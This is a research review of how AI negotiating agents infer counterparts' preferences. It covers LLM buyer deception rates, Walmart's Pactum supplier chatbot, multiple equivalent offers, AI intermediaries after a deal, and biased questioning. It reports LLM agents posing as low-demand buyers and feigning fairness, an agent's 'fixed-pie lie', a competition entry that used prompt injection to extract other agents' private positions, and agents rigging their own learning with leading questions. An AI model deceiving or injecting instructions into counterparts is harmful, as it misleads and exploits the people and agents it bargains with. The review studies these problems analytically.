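A seller could learn a lot from these messages, even though they are cheap talk. By Bayes' rule, a message that suggests low demand raises the probability of low demand from 50 per cent to 52.1/(52.1 + 4.0), or about 93 per cent. A message that reveals nothing leaves it at about 49 per cent, because both types of buyer withhold information about equally often.

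Counting only outright lies understates how often buyers tried to mislead. With access to the buyers' private reasoning as well, the classifier labelled 13.8 per cent of high-demand buyers' turns as attempts to pass as low-demand buyers, compared with 1.3 per cent of low-demand buyers' turns for the reverse. The rate rose with model capability, from 4.5 per cent of turns for the weakest models to 6.9 per cent for the middle tier and 11.1 per cent for each provider's flagship.

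High-demand buyers posed as low-demand ones in 9.2 per cent of turns when they were the less patient side by the widest margin, and in 17.8 per cent when both sides were patient. Theory predicts the opposite pattern, because revealing high demand leaves a buyer more exposed when it is impatient to agree.

Buyers' offers also often revealed their demand. When they proposed first, buyers with high demand asked for an average of 77.8 units and those with low demand asked for 41.6. A buyer that says nothing about demand but asks for 78 units has effectively disclosed it, so a seller that reads only the messages will miss useful evidence.

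In 56.5 per cent of turns, the classifier labelled the buyer or seller as appealing to fairness while reasoning only about its own interests. A self-interested party can propose a fair deal, so these turns aren't necessarily lies. Liang and Xu treat the labels as exploratory because people haven't validated them.

### When the counterpart is a person

Liang and Xu studied models negotiating with each other so that people's reactions wouldn't affect the results. Those reactions matter a lot for an agent that will negotiate with people. Someone who notices that an agent has misread them may correct it, take advantage of the mistake or stop answering. The readers of frozen transcripts in the first audit couldn't ask follow-up questions, so the audit doesn't show how well an agent would recover from misreading someone.

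People's preferences also don't come as a table of numerical weights. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) described a market in which agents traded books on behalf of the company's employees. After a five-minute chat about what someone liked to read, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with the person's own on 61 per cent of pairs, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because they knew too little about the people they represented. Those people wanted their agents to understand them, but a counterpart in a negotiation may have reason to hide their preferences.

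*PieArena* (2026) tested language-model agents against people and each other in negotiations from business-school courses, and several agents matched or outperformed top students. But an agent can score well by opening with a strong demand even if it has the other side's priorities wrong, so results like these can't replace a direct test of what the agent believes.

Researchers could run the projection test on conversations between people. The campsite players had assigned priorities, so a model could read the same chat twice, with a different payoff table each time. Any change in its answers would reveal projection. Researchers would need live negotiations to find out how projection affects an agent's questions and how people respond to them.

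## Supplier negotiations by chatbot: Walmart and Pactum

Walmart has been negotiating with some of its suppliers through a chatbot since early 2021. Unlike most participants in laboratory studies, these suppliers have real money at stake. But outsiders know much less about what the chatbot learns from them than about what agents learn from participants in those studies.

The best-known account is *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations*, which Remko Van Hoek of the University of Arkansas and his co-authors published in Harvard Business Review in November 2022. One co-author, Michael DeWitt, was a Walmart vice president in charge of sourcing, so the article wasn't an independent audit.

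### What the chatbot trades

Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers. About a fifth of its deals with them are standard agreements that nobody negotiates, because a buyer's time would cost more than a better deal would bring in. According to *Chatbot Negotiations*, a summary by the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School, Walmart tried to improve some of these deals in a three-month pilot in Canada. It used software from Pactum to negotiate with 89 suppliers of goods used in its stores, such as shopping carts.

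Walmart wanted better payment schedules and was willing to relax its standard right to terminate the contract in return. It also let the chatbot offer suppliers opportunities to grow in exchange for lower prices. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation*, based on research at dozens of organisations, gives examples of such trades. A buyer might replace its right to end a contract at will with a requirement to give 60 days' written notice, or pay sooner in return for a discount.

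Before the chatbot contacts anyone, Pactum's staff ask the client what terms it wants, which trade-offs it would accept and which limits it won't cross. The chatbot then asks suppliers questions that prompt them to reveal their preferences, as Kahn (2021) reports in *This A.I. startup is saving Walmart and other big companies millions*. It looks for the deal worth most to the client while trying to satisfy the supplier. It also repeats back what people have said so that they feel listened to. Laboratory studies show that the wording of a question affects how truthfully people answer, but none of these accounts quotes an actual question, so it's unclear how neutral the chatbot's wording is.

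### How fixed the script is

Walmart's buyers supplied scenarios, and Pactum's software turned them into negotiation scripts. ASCM, an association for supply chain managers, describes precise limits on what the chatbot can concede. MIT Sloan Management Review calls the outcomes "deterministic" and says this rules out surprises. But Pactum's co-founder, Martin Rand, told Kahn that the system tries different tactics and improves with each negotiation. Both descriptions could be true if the software changes between negotiations but follows fixed rules during each one.

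Fixed rules would let suppliers learn too. If the same answers always lead to the same offers, suppliers who compare their negotiations could work out which answers bring the best terms.

The published accounts don't show whether the chatbot has a model of the supplier's preferences or, if it does, how the supplier's answers change it. The chatbot could follow a branching script, in which a supplier that mentions cash flow gets an offer of early payment. It could also estimate what each term is worth to the supplier and calculate an offer from that, and the supplier might not be able to tell the difference.

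Jacob Gorm Larsen, head of digital procurement at the shipping company Maersk, told Kahn that making people choose between alternatives gradually shows each side's "value function", meaning the trade-offs it cares about. This suggests that the chatbot estimates preferences, but Maersk was still planning its own trial of the software at the time, and Larsen didn't explain how the value function is calculated. Pactum's *Capture savings* says that the software records every offer, counter-offer and decision, so the company should have the data to test any such estimates, but the published accounts include no such test.

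### Learning from a choice between offers

An agent can learn about the other side's preferences without asking directly, by offering several packages at once that are equally good for itself and seeing which one the other side prefers. Negotiation researchers call these multiple equivalent simultaneous offers, or MESOs. The Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School, in *MESO Negotiation Strategies and Negotiation Techniques*, describes learning from the other side's choice as one of the main benefits of MESOs.

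Suppose a retailer is about to place a $100,000 order and normally pays after 30 days. Each further 30 days' delay is worth $500 to the retailer. It offers the supplier a choice of two packages, both with the same notice of termination:

| Package | Gain to retailer | Cost to supplier short of cash | Cost to supplier with spare cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% discount, payment after 30 days | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
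| No discount, payment after 90 days | $1,000 | $2,000 | $500 |

A 30-day delay costs the first supplier $1,000 and the second only $250, so the first prefers the discount and the second prefers to wait. If *c* is the cost of a 30-day delay to a supplier, it will prefer the discount when

$$2c > 1{,}000, \quad \text{or} \quad c > 500$$

The $500 threshold is also what the delay is worth to the retailer, so the choice shows which side cares more about payment time. The retailer needs to know this to propose a trade.

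If the supplier chooses the discount, the retailer can offer to pay immediately in return for a larger discount of 1.75 per cent. The retailer then gains 1,750 − 500 = $1,250, and the deal costs the cash-short supplier 1,750 − 1,000 = $750. Both are $250 better off than with the first package.

The choice doesn't show how much more the supplier cares about payment time. A supplier with a delay cost of $600 would also choose the 1 per cent discount, but would reject the new offer, which would cost it $1,150. Another pair of equal packages with only these two terms wouldn't help, because the retailer would still be trading time for money at the same rate. To learn more, the retailer could offer a choice between the 1 per cent discount and payment after 60 days with no discount. The supplier would choose the discount only if a 30-day delay cost it more than $1,000. But the second package is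 worth only $500 to the retailer, so offering it could lose the retailer money.

A supplier's choice of package, like an offer, is more credible than a statement if the supplier has to stick to it. If the choice only opens further bargaining, the supplier may have a reason to mislead. The retailer also reveals its own preferences if it truthfully calls the packages equal, because the supplier can then work out that a 30-day delay is worth half a per cent of the order to the retailer. But the supplier can't easily tell whether the claim is true.

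The Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School's *The Value of Making Several Offers in Business Negotiations* describes a software company that offered clients three supposedly equivalent packages:

- standard software for $1 million, payable in 30 days
- enhanced software for $1.35 million, payable in 30 days
- standard software for $1.5 million, payable in 120 days

A client who chooses the enhanced software over the standard version with the same payment date must think the enhancements are worth at least $350,000. The last package would be equivalent to the first only if waiting an extra 90 days cost the seller half a million dollars, so it was probably much better for the seller. The company's profits rose after it began making such offers, but other changes could explain the rise.

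Experiments also support the method. Leonardelli, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Multiple equivalent simultaneous offers (MESOs) reduce the negotiator dilemma*, compared opening with a choice of offers to opening with a single package in six experiments. They concluded that the choice improved both economic results and relations between the parties. These gains don't necessarily mean that the people making the offers learned much, because a recipient with two packages to choose from is more likely to find one that suits them, which can raise joint value by itself.

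Pactum's chatbot may use something similar, since it presents suppliers with alternatives. No published account says whether those alternatives are equally good for Walmart.

### Deal rates and savings

The reported savings have grown as Walmart has expanded the programme:

| Stage | Suppliers that agreed a deal | Average saving |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian pilot, 2021 | 64% | 1.5% |
| Canada, the United States, Chile and South Africa, late 2022 | 68% | 3% |
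| After expansion to mid-sized suppliers, about 2023 | not reported | 7–10% |

The first two rows come from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School and the last from MIT Sloan Management Review. The chatbot may have improved, but the mix of suppliers also changed, and the savings may not have been calculated the same way each time. In 2021, Rand gave Kahn another measure, a gain in profitability of 2.8 to 6.8 per cent on each supplier deal.

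Newer figures are hard to find. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) reported in July that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone were "running AI negotiators at scale", but gave no deal rates or savings for Walmart.

The pilot had no control group, so its results can't show how much the chatbot contributed. Many of these suppliers had never been able to negotiate with Walmart before, and some might have accepted the same trade in an email with two boxes to tick. A better test would randomly assign similar suppliers to the chatbot, a human buyer or a fixed list of offers.

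The average saving may also cover only the suppliers that reached a deal. If so, and if the suppliers' contracts were of similar size, the saving across the whole pilot was 0.64 × 1.5 per cent, or just under 1 per cent. That could still be worthwhile for Walmart, since the software can run 2,000 negotiations at once.

Pactum has an interest in reporting large savings. Under one of the pricing plans that Kahn describes, it charges $120,000 a year and takes 25 per cent of the client's first-year gains, minus the annual fee. It earns extra once those gains pass $480,000, and a supplier's losses don't reduce its share.

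### What suppliers thought, and what they may have lost

Suppliers seem to have liked the chatbot, but sources differ on what the 83 per cent figure measures. The Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School reports that 83 per cent of suppliers that reached a deal in the pilot spoke favourably about the negotiations. In MIT Sloan Management Review, 83 per cent liked being able to make a counter-offer, and 67 per cent found the system easy to use. A company release quoted in PYMNTS's *Walmart Reportedly Finds 75% of Vendors Prefer Negotiating With Chatbot* instead gives 83 per cent as the share that found it easy to use.

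If the first version is right, the 83 per cent figure leaves out the suppliers that didn't reach a deal. About 57 of the 89 suppliers the chatbot approached reached one, so the figure represents about 47 suppliers, or 53 per cent of those approached. Some of the others might have been just as positive, but suppliers that disliked the process were probably more likely to give up.

Suppliers had good reason to like the chatbot because they could negotiate at their own pace, and many would otherwise have been given a standard contract with no negotiation. Some told Pactum that they felt more "heard" than they ever had by Walmart, but a small supplier may hesitate to criticise a system belonging to such a large customer. A teaching case from the Thunderbird School of Global Management on Pactum's work for Walmart and Maersk mentions difficulties in maintaining supplier relationships.

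None of these figures measures what suppliers lost by revealing their preferences. In the earlier example, once the retailer learns that a 30-day delay costs the supplier $1,000, it can ask for a discount of almost 2 per cent in return for immediate payment. The supplier is barely better off than with the 1 per cent discount, and the retailer keeps nearly all of the $500 that the trade creates. If the retailer withdraws the first package, it may be able to demand even more. The supplier might still report that it found the chatbot easy to use and was pleased to be paid early.

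To measure this loss, researchers would need to know the suppliers' costs as well as Walmart's savings. They could compare suppliers that answered the chatbot's questions with similar ones that received the same opening offers but no questions.

### Duties towards the other side

Pactum's chatbot negotiates for Walmart, and the published accounts describe no duty to use a supplier's answers for the supplier's benefit, as an intermediary serving both sides might have. But even an agent that represents only one side could have some obligations to the other.

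In October 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms about how AI agents should negotiate for people. According to *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026), a Swedish summary of the report, two people familiar with the matter said the company wanted to understand how lawyers press a client's case while accepting that the outcome should be reasonable. The work covers haggling over goods, customer service disputes and salary negotiations. Anthropic declined to comment.

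One idea was to have users sign a document stating the agent's task and rules, much like a power of attorney. It could clarify the agent's duties to its user, but it wouldn't necessarily protect the other side, which might never see it. Anthropic was also considering how often an agent should check with its user, and how suspicious it should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid".

In their report on Project Swap, Anthropic's book-trading experiment, the company's researchers discuss how American stockbrokers must seek the best available price for their clients and advisers must pass licensing exams. They suggest that agents may need comparable requirements, plus a test of whether they have understood their client. These requirements also don't settle what an agent may do with information from the other side. A useful rule for a supplier chatbot might be that it can't describe two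 packages as equally good for its client when they aren't.

An agent that also considers the other side may do only slightly worse for its client. In Project Swap, Anthropic told half of the agents to be ruthless and the other half to also try to get everyone a book they liked. Colliander reports that the ruthless agents did better by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, while moving from Anthropic's cheapest model to a more powerful one improved results six times as much. But these agents were trading books among colleagues, and a company negotiating thousands of contracts might gain much more from being ruthless.

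Some ways of learning preferences would be hard to defend under any duty of fairness. In a competition with more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, one of the strongest entries used prompt injection, hiding instructions in messages to manipulate the models that read them. According to PYMNTS, it tricked other agents into revealing their private negotiating positions.

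## A neutral intermediary that questions both sides

A supplier that tells Pactum's chatbot it is short of cash reveals this to the party it is bargaining with. It might speak more freely to someone with no stake in the terms, as people do with a mediator who hears each side in private. A language model can mediate cheaply, and in a 2026 experiment most pairs of negotiators accepted the changes a language model suggested to their deal.

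### Reopening a finished deal

The Harvard economist Howard Raiffa proposed bringing in the neutral party after the bargaining instead of during it. *Post-settlement settlements* (Raiffa, 1985) gave the procedure its name:

1. The two sides bargain as usual and reach a deal.
2. A third party talks to each side separately and in confidence about what it wants.
3. The third party proposes a new deal, which replaces the first one only if both sides accept it.

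The first deal becomes each side's fallback. If *d* is that deal and *p* is the proposal, two self-interested parties will agree to the change only if

$$U_A(p) \ge U_A(d) \quad \text{and} \quad U_B(p) \ge U_B(d)$$

In the spice game, an intermediary that learned both players' priority orders could replace an even split, which gives each player 25 points, with the trade that gives each 35. Neither player would have to reveal anything to the other, so neither would face the disclosure dilemma in its usual form.

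In *Contributions of Applied Systems Analysis to International Negotiation*, Raiffa argued that negotiated outcomes are often inefficient and that neutral analysts could look for changes that benefit everyone. Weiss's *Congratulations, You Reached Agreement. Now Can You Make It Better?* describes a version without a third party, in which the two sides ask each other whether they can improve the agreement for both. This is easier to arrange, but each side has to disclose its interests to the other.

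The procedure can recover value that both sides missed, but it can't return value that one side took from the other. If the agent in the spice game has used the fixed-pie lie to get 41 points to the person's 26, for example, the deal is already Pareto-efficient, so the agent would reject any change that helped the person.

### What changes once the price is fixed

People might also be franker after a deal than before it. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, give the example of a buyer who urgently needs a web domain for a product launch. While they are negotiating the price, the buyer hides the deadline because the seller could use it to hold out for more. The seller also wants to close quickly but hides this to avoid seeming eager. Once they agree on a price, neither can use the other's hurry to change it, so both can admit that they want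 a quick transfer.

An experiment on procurement auctions by Sander Onderstal and Yang Yang (2020), which Yang and Nyarko describe, provides some evidence for this. Suppliers knew which location the buyer most wanted for a project, and it was sometimes also the cheapest for them to build on. If they recommended it before the auction, competition would pass the saving on to the buyer, whereas a winner who recommended it afterwards could keep the saving. Only 42 per cent of bidders recommended the buyer's preferred location beforehand, compared with 94 per cent of winners afterwards.

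A sceptic could reply that the second stage is just another negotiation in which each side has a better fallback. Yang and Nyarko cite studies in which better fallbacks didn't make negotiators more open and may have made them less so. They also cite a theoretical result that adding a mediator does not by itself give rational parties a reason to disclose.

The objection is partly right, because the two sides still have to divide whatever the new deal adds. Suppose a transfer within two days is worth $600 to the buyer and costs the seller $100 in extra work. The intermediary proposes that the buyer pay an amount halfway between the two figures:

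| What the buyer says speed is worth | Extra payment | Buyer's true gain | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $600 (true) | $350 | $250 | $250 |
| $200 (false) | $150 | $450 | $50 |

The buyer gains $200 by lying, so Yang and Nyarko go too far when they write that disclosure at this stage can at worst bring no benefit. But the buyer has much less at stake now than when the whole price was open, and a buyer who understates the value of a quick transfer by too much will lose it. If the seller also prefers a quick transfer, the seller needs no compensation for it, and neither side has much reason to hide anything.

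Negotiators who expect an intermediary may also bargain differently from the start. They might push harder on price because someone else will handle the remaining terms, or they might leave those terms out.

An AI mediator can also step in before there is a deal. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) compared AI and human mediators who could intervene after any message in a dispute between a buyer and a seller. The AI suggested trade-offs more often than the humans did. When there was a lot to gain from trading, sellers scored more points with the AI than with a human (p = .04), but a gain for sellers is weaker evidence of a better agreement than a gain in joint value. Because nothing is settled when this kind of mediator steps in, the parties have more to lose by being candid than they would after a deal.

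### Three minutes with GPT-4.1

Yang and Nyarko tested Raiffa's procedure in January 2026 with 344 people recruited online. In each pair, one person played a geography teacher who had bought a web domain by mistake, and the other played a small-business owner who wanted it. They bargained by text chat and could make binding offers of a price and, optionally, other terms. Each participant earned $3 plus a bonus of up to $3, depending on how good the final agreement was for them. The instructions stressed that both members of a pair could earn a high bonus.

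The control group kept whatever deal they made. In the treatment group, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 interviewed each side privately for three minutes after the deal. It could read the agreement and the chat but not the participants' confidential instructions, though participants could paste in parts of them. It first asked who the person was and what they hoped to get from the sale, then suggested terms that might interest them. A second GPT-4.1 agent read both interviews and drafted a new agreement. Each person saw the old and new versions side by side and privately accepted or rejected the new one.

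Both sides accepted the proposal in 65 of 75 pairs, one side accepted it in nine, and neither did in the remaining pair. The proposals left the price alone in 73 pairs and lowered it in two. They added terms other than price, which only 12 of the 75 original deals had included. In 70 pairs, the proposal covered when to close the sale and how to pay, and in 65 it covered the transfer of the domain and who would pay the fees. Some proposals also included assurances about the domain or written documentation.

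The treatment group was more satisfied on most measures. The table gives average ratings on a seven-point scale for the 319 people who reached a deal and completed the survey.

| Statement | Control | With intermediary | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| I am satisfied with the final agreement | 4.90 | 5.64 | 0.74 |
| The agreement feels fair to both sides | 4.84 | 5.55 | 0.71 |
| I am satisfied with the process | 5.20 | 5.84 | 0.64 |
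| I think the other side is satisfied | 5.64 | 5.99 | 0.35 |
| The agreement is clear and easy to implement | 6.17 | 6.21 | 0.04 |

All the differences except the last are statistically significant. The 95 per cent confidence interval for satisfaction with the agreement runs from 0.38 to 1.11, so the effect is probably real, though its size is uncertain. Oddly, terms about payment and transfer did not make the agreements seem clearer, but the control group's rating was already so high that there was little room for improvement.

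### Acceptance as evidence

Participants accepted the model's proposals in 139 of 150 individual decisions, and Yang and Nyarko infer from this rate that the model routinely found Pareto improvements. The experiment can't confirm this directly, because participants had no table of points for calculating what each deal was worth. The rate could also reflect a general willingness to accept harmless proposals, even ones that did nothing for the participants. The instructions had told them that the AI would look for "win-win improvements" and that terms other than price would count towards their bonus, so a longer agreement may have looked safer.

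The higher satisfaction has a similar problem, because the control group had no conversation after the deal. Some of the difference may come from three minutes of attention, or from hearing that an AI had improved the agreement. Yang and Nyarko acknowledge this and suggest giving the control group a comparable interview.

Another useful comparison would be to offer every pair the same list of extra terms, without any interview. The proposals included much the same terms from one pair to the next, and most of the original deals contained only a price. If people accepted a sensible checklist as often as they accepted the model's proposals, the model's success would be due to its knowledge of what a domain sale involves rather than to learning what these particular people wanted.

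Public recognition or promotion was the most common topic, coming up in 109 of 152 interviews, but only 29 of the 105 people who took a position on it clearly wanted it. Since so few people wanted it, the interviewer probably raised it often, which in a three-minute interview leaves less time for what the person does want. But many of the pairs had overlooked everything except price, and an interviewer that only waited for people to volunteer their wishes might have learned little.

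The experiment also doesn't test whether people disclose more after a deal than before one, which would require interviewing some pairs before they had agreed on a price. The secrets came from a role sheet, so participants risked nothing of their own by revealing them. A business owner with a real deadline might be more cautious, but an experiment with one invented sale and a small bonus can't measure how much more.

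### Earlier systems that few people used

Researchers tried Raiffa's idea in software long before language models. Rangaswamy and Shell built a program called Negotiation Assistant, described in *Using computers to realize joint gains in negotiations* (1997). Each negotiator first entered how much they valued the possible terms, and the program used these figures to score offers. When a pair reached a deal, the program suggested changes that would help at least one side without hurting the other.

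The program seems to have helped people during the bargaining. In a simulated sale, 29 of 68 pairs who used it reached a deal that took advantage of their different priorities, compared with 4 of 34 pairs who negotiated face to face or by email. The stage after the deal helped much less.

The Inspire system, launched on the web in 1996, worked in a similar way. Two companies negotiated the price, delivery time, payment time and returns policy for bicycle parts, with 180 possible deals. If a pair's deal was inefficient, the system showed them up to five efficient alternatives. The pair could also propose others, and the original deal stood unless they agreed on a new one. *Negotiating Inefficient Compromises* (Cray and Kersten, 1999) analysed the system's early users, and *Why can't we settle again?* (Gettinger, Filzmoser and Köszegi, 2016) studied a later group. The figures for Negotiation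 Assistant and the later Inspire study come from Yang and Nyarko.

| Study | Inefficient deals | Tried to improve the deal | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rangaswamy and Shell | 14 pairs | 6 pairs | 3 pairs |
| Cray and Kersten | 318 people | 66 people | about 40 people |
| Gettinger and colleagues | 163 pairs | 52 pairs | 21 pairs |

Cray and Kersten count a person as successful only if they ended up with an efficient deal, so the last column excludes anyone who made a smaller improvement. Only about one in eight people succeeded in each of the two Inspire studies.

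It is puzzling that people turned down a chance to improve their deal at no risk. Cray and Kersten found that most users valued the scores, and that those who declined to continue valued them about as much as those who went on. How friendly the other side had seemed didn't affect the decision either. People who had made more offers were more likely to continue, perhaps because they had built up momentum or because a difficult negotiation had left them unhappy with the result.

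Yang and Nyarko point to the design of the systems. Both programs based their suggestions on preferences that people had stated before bargaining, and some of Rangaswamy and Shell's participants said that theirs had since changed. For example, a buyer of bicycle parts might start out caring most about fast delivery, then realize during the talks that the returns policy matters more. The program would still suggest accepting a worse returns policy in exchange for faster delivery. Inspire did not let people revise their preferences at this stage.

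To improve a deal, people also had to go back to the other side. Participants in the 1997 study said this revived the unpleasant part of bargaining, and in the later Inspire study, only about half of the pairs who tried to improve their deal exchanged two or more messages. GPT-4.1 briefly interviewed people about their preferences after the deal and drafted a new agreement, which they only had to accept or reject.

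These are plausible reasons for the higher uptake in 2026, but the tasks also differed. The bicycle deals already settled all four issues, so any improvement meant taking back something one side had won. Most of the domain deals had settled only the price, so the model could add terms without taking anything away. Its 87 per cent acceptance rate isn't comparable with the success rates for Inspire, because those measured improvement against people's stated preferences. Giving the language model the bicycle-parts task would show how much of the difference comes from the interview.

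### Loyalty to both sides

An intermediary that hears both sides' secrets could do a lot of damage by misusing them. Yang and Nyarko call theirs an "information fiduciary", a term from a debate about technology companies. The law requires a fiduciary to act in another person's interest. The legal scholar Jack Balkin argued that companies such as Facebook and Google should owe their users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty, much as doctors and lawyers owe them to their patients and clients.

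In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, Khan and Pozen (2019) object that such a company can't be loyal to its users while its directors have to serve its shareholders. Facebook, for example, profits when people use it compulsively, and making it less addictive would cost shareholders money. In their view, the duties to shareholders would override those to users unless legislators changed corporate law. They also fear that the reassuring label would weaken support for stronger regulation of the companies' power.

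In *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, Tuch (2021) replies that Khan and Pozen confuse companies with the people who run them. Corporate law imposes its duties on directors, while Balkin's proposal would impose duties on the company. Directors would have to ensure that the company met those duties, just as they must ensure that it obeys other laws. Investment firms such as BlackRock already owe duties to their customers while their directors owe duties to shareholders.

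However, Tuch accepts that a real conflict can arise when one fiduciary serves two clients with competing interests, as an intermediary in a negotiation does. Yang and Nyarko argue that Khan and Pozen's objection has less force against their proposed intermediary because it serves two people in a single sale and doesn't make money from those people's information. This argument addresses the conflict between profit and loyalty, but not the conflict between the two clients.

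In the spice game, an intermediary that starts from the even split can choose among several proposals that leave both sides better off:

| Proposal | Person's points | Agent's points |
|---|---|---|
| Person gets all spices and two bananas | 26 | 41 |
| Person gets all spices and bananas | 35 | 35 |
| Person gets all spices and bananas and three gold | 41 | 26 |

A representative of the person would push for the last proposal, and a representative of the agent would push for the first. An intermediary loyal to both needs a rule for sharing the gains. Equal gains are an obvious choice when everyone's points are known. Outside the laboratory, though, the intermediary has only what each side tells it, and each side can shift the result in its favour by exaggerating or understating what it wants. GPT-4.1 largely avoided the problem by leaving the price unchanged, but this rule favours whoever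 got the better price in the first place.

Confidentiality is also hard to guarantee, because the proposal itself can reveal a secret. If the original deal had no closing date and the new one requires a transfer within two days, the seller can guess that the buyer is in a hurry. This does little harm in a single sale with a fixed price. But if a supplier negotiates with the same retailer every year, the retailer could use what it learned about the supplier to get better terms next time.

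The supplier would also want to know who runs the intermediary. If the retailer provides it, the conflict between profit and loyalty returns, since the retailer would benefit from reading the interviews before the next negotiation. A legal duty could forbid that, but the supplier would need a way to check that the retailer complied.

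## How an agent's own strategy enters its model of the person

The intermediary in the domain sale had no stake in the terms, but it still chose what to ask about. An agent that bargains for one side also makes offers, reveals or hides its own priorities, and makes assumptions when the person says nothing. These choices affect what the person says and how the agent interprets it. Even if the agent records every word correctly, its estimate of the person's preferences can still reflect its own strategy.

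### Allowing for the agent's conduct

To use Bayes' rule, an agent needs the chance that a person with given priorities would give a particular answer. That chance also depends on how the agent has behaved:

$$P(h \mid e, c) = \frac{P(e \mid h, c)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(e \mid h', c)\,P(h')}$$

Here *h* is a possible priority order, *e* is the person's answer and *c* is the agent's conduct, including its questions, offers, disclosures and tone.

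Suppose an agent in the spice game wants iron most and spices least, and thinks the person is equally likely to have the same order of preferences or the reverse. It asks what the person wants most, and the person says spices. If people answer truthfully 90 per cent of the time, the agent should be 90 per cent confident in that answer. If the agent had opened by demanding nearly everything, and this had cut truthfulness to 60 per cent, the same answer would justify only 60 per cent confidence.

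The difference can change which offer the agent should make. An even split gives the agent 25 points whatever the person wants. Trading by priority gives it 35 if the person wants spices. If the person wants iron instead, we assume they refuse the trade and the agent gets its fallback of 4.

| Chance that the answer is true | Expected points from proposing the trade | Points from an even split |
|---|---|---|
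| 90% | 0.9 × 35 + 0.1 × 4 = 31.9 | 25 |
| 60% | 0.6 × 35 + 0.4 × 4 = 22.6 | 25 |

An agent that ignores the effect of its own toughness will propose the trade when the even split is the better choice. Repeating the question could make matters worse. After three matching answers, an agent that still assumes 90 per cent truthfulness will be 99.9 per cent confident in the answer. The right figure is 77 per cent if the person decides afresh each time whether to lie, and only 60 per cent if they repeat their first answer.

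The drop to 60 per cent is invented, because Mell and colleagues measured how willing people were to deceive after facing a tough agent, not how often they lied to it.

An agent's interests can also distort its starting assumptions, *P*(*h*), and the negotiation can change the preferences the agent is trying to learn.

### Questions that look for confirmation

People who have a theory about someone tend to ask questions that fit it. Snyder and Swann (1978), in *Hypothesis-Testing Processes in Social Interaction*, gave women at the University of Minnesota a description of a typical extravert or a typical introvert and asked them to find out whether another student matched it. Each woman chose 12 questions from a list of 26. Those testing for extraversion chose more questions like "What would you do if you wanted to liven things up at a party?", while those testing for introversion chose more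 like "What things do you dislike about loud parties?"

Almost anyone can answer both questions, whatever their personality. In 40 actual interviews, the answers made the students seem to fit the theory. Twelve judges, who heard only the answers and didn't know what the study was about, rated the students questioned about extraversion as more extraverted, confident, poised and energetic than the others. The differences on six other traits could have been due to chance.

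The habit persisted when some participants learned that only 7 of the 30 members of the other student's sorority were extraverts. They chose much the same questions as those who learned that 23 were. Offering $25 for the most informative set of questions made no difference either. The prize went to one of only two participants who planned equal numbers of extravert and introvert questions.

The list may have exaggerated the effect. It contained only five neutral questions, so everyone had to choose at least seven that leaned one way or the other. But Van Kleef and De Dreu (2002) reported in *Social Value Orientation and Impression Formation* that negotiators behaved similarly when they wrote their own questions. Both selfish and cooperative negotiators tried to confirm what they had heard about the other side.

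Leading questions can also change how people bargain. In *The influence of power on the information search, impression formation, and demands* (2004), the weaker party in a negotiation demanded less after leading questions about their willingness to cooperate, and more after leading questions about their willingness to compete. An agent that asked such questions could not then use the person's offers as independent confirmation, because the questions would already have influenced them.

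A question can suggest an answer and still be informative. The campsite agent in *ASTRA* asked whether food was its partner's lowest priority, and the partner could have said no. A request like "Tell me what you like about spices" is less informative because nearly everyone can think of something. Suppose 95 per cent of people who want spices most would say something in their favour, and so would 80 per cent of people who want them least. If the two groups are equally common, a favourable remark raises the chance that the person wants spices most from 50 to only 54 per cent. Konishi and colleagues' proportional rule would raise it to 80 per cent, because it treats the remark as if the person had volunteered it.

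An agent makes this mistake if it can predict, before asking, which way its belief will move on average. In the example, 87.5 per cent of people would make a favourable remark. If the agent moves from 50 to 80 per cent after a remark and stays at 50 otherwise, its average belief after asking will be about 76 per cent. With the correct calculation, its belief rises to about 54 per cent after a remark and falls to 20 per cent without one, so the average stays at 50.

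*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) studies the same problem in programs that learn what people want while acting on what they have learned. It calls a learning process "unriggable" if the program can't steer it towards a preferred conclusion. A process meets the stricter condition of being "uninfluenceable" if what the program learns depends only on facts about the world that it can't control. If a negotiating agent can choose its questions and earns more when it believes the person wants spices, it has an incentive to rig its own learning unless its designers prevent this.

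Leading questions can also mislead observers. In *Where Leading Questions Can Lead*, Swann, Giuliano and Wegner (1982) argued that observers assume a questioner has some basis for asking a leading question, so they treat the question itself as evidence about the person answering. A second program that reads the transcript to check the agent's conclusions could make the same mistake.

### How treatment changes what people say

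An agent's offers and disclosures also affect what people tell and offer it. People sent more messages about their preferences to the IAGO agents that refused to answer questions, and MERN's toughness seems to have led people to offer it better deals.

Expectations can have a similar effect. Snyder and Swann (1978), in *Behavioral Confirmation in Social Interaction*, found that people were more hostile when their partner expected them to be hostile. The campsite agent could cause similar escalation, because it bargains harder with partners it has classified as greedy. If the person responds by demanding more, the agent will take this as confirmation that the person is greedy, although they might have made concessions to a gentler agent.

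MERN partly accounts for its own influence, because its predictions depend on how many chips it has already revealed. To learn how its toughness affects people's truthfulness, an agent would have to vary its toughness at random and have some way to find out who had lied. If it is tough only with people it already rates as untrustworthy, its data can't show whether they lied because it was tough or would have lied anyway.

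### Filling gaps and projecting

When a person hasn't said enough to settle their priorities, many agents fill the gap with a guess based on their own interests. The IAGO agents choose whichever remaining priority order would benefit them most, and the campsite agent assumes the opposite of its own order. Guessing isn't a problem if the agent accounts for the chance that it is wrong. If three orders are equally likely, the agent's favourite has a one-in-three chance of being right, and the agent should give it no more weight than that when interpreting the next offer. The campsite agent gives its guess more weight than it should, so it can mistake a concession for greed.

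Projection is harder to find because nobody wrote it as a rule. Li and colleagues showed that giving a language model a different payoff table changed what it inferred from the same transcript. The model was about as accurate in the role of negotiator as in the role of outside analyst, so taking part in the negotiation offered no clear protection against projection.

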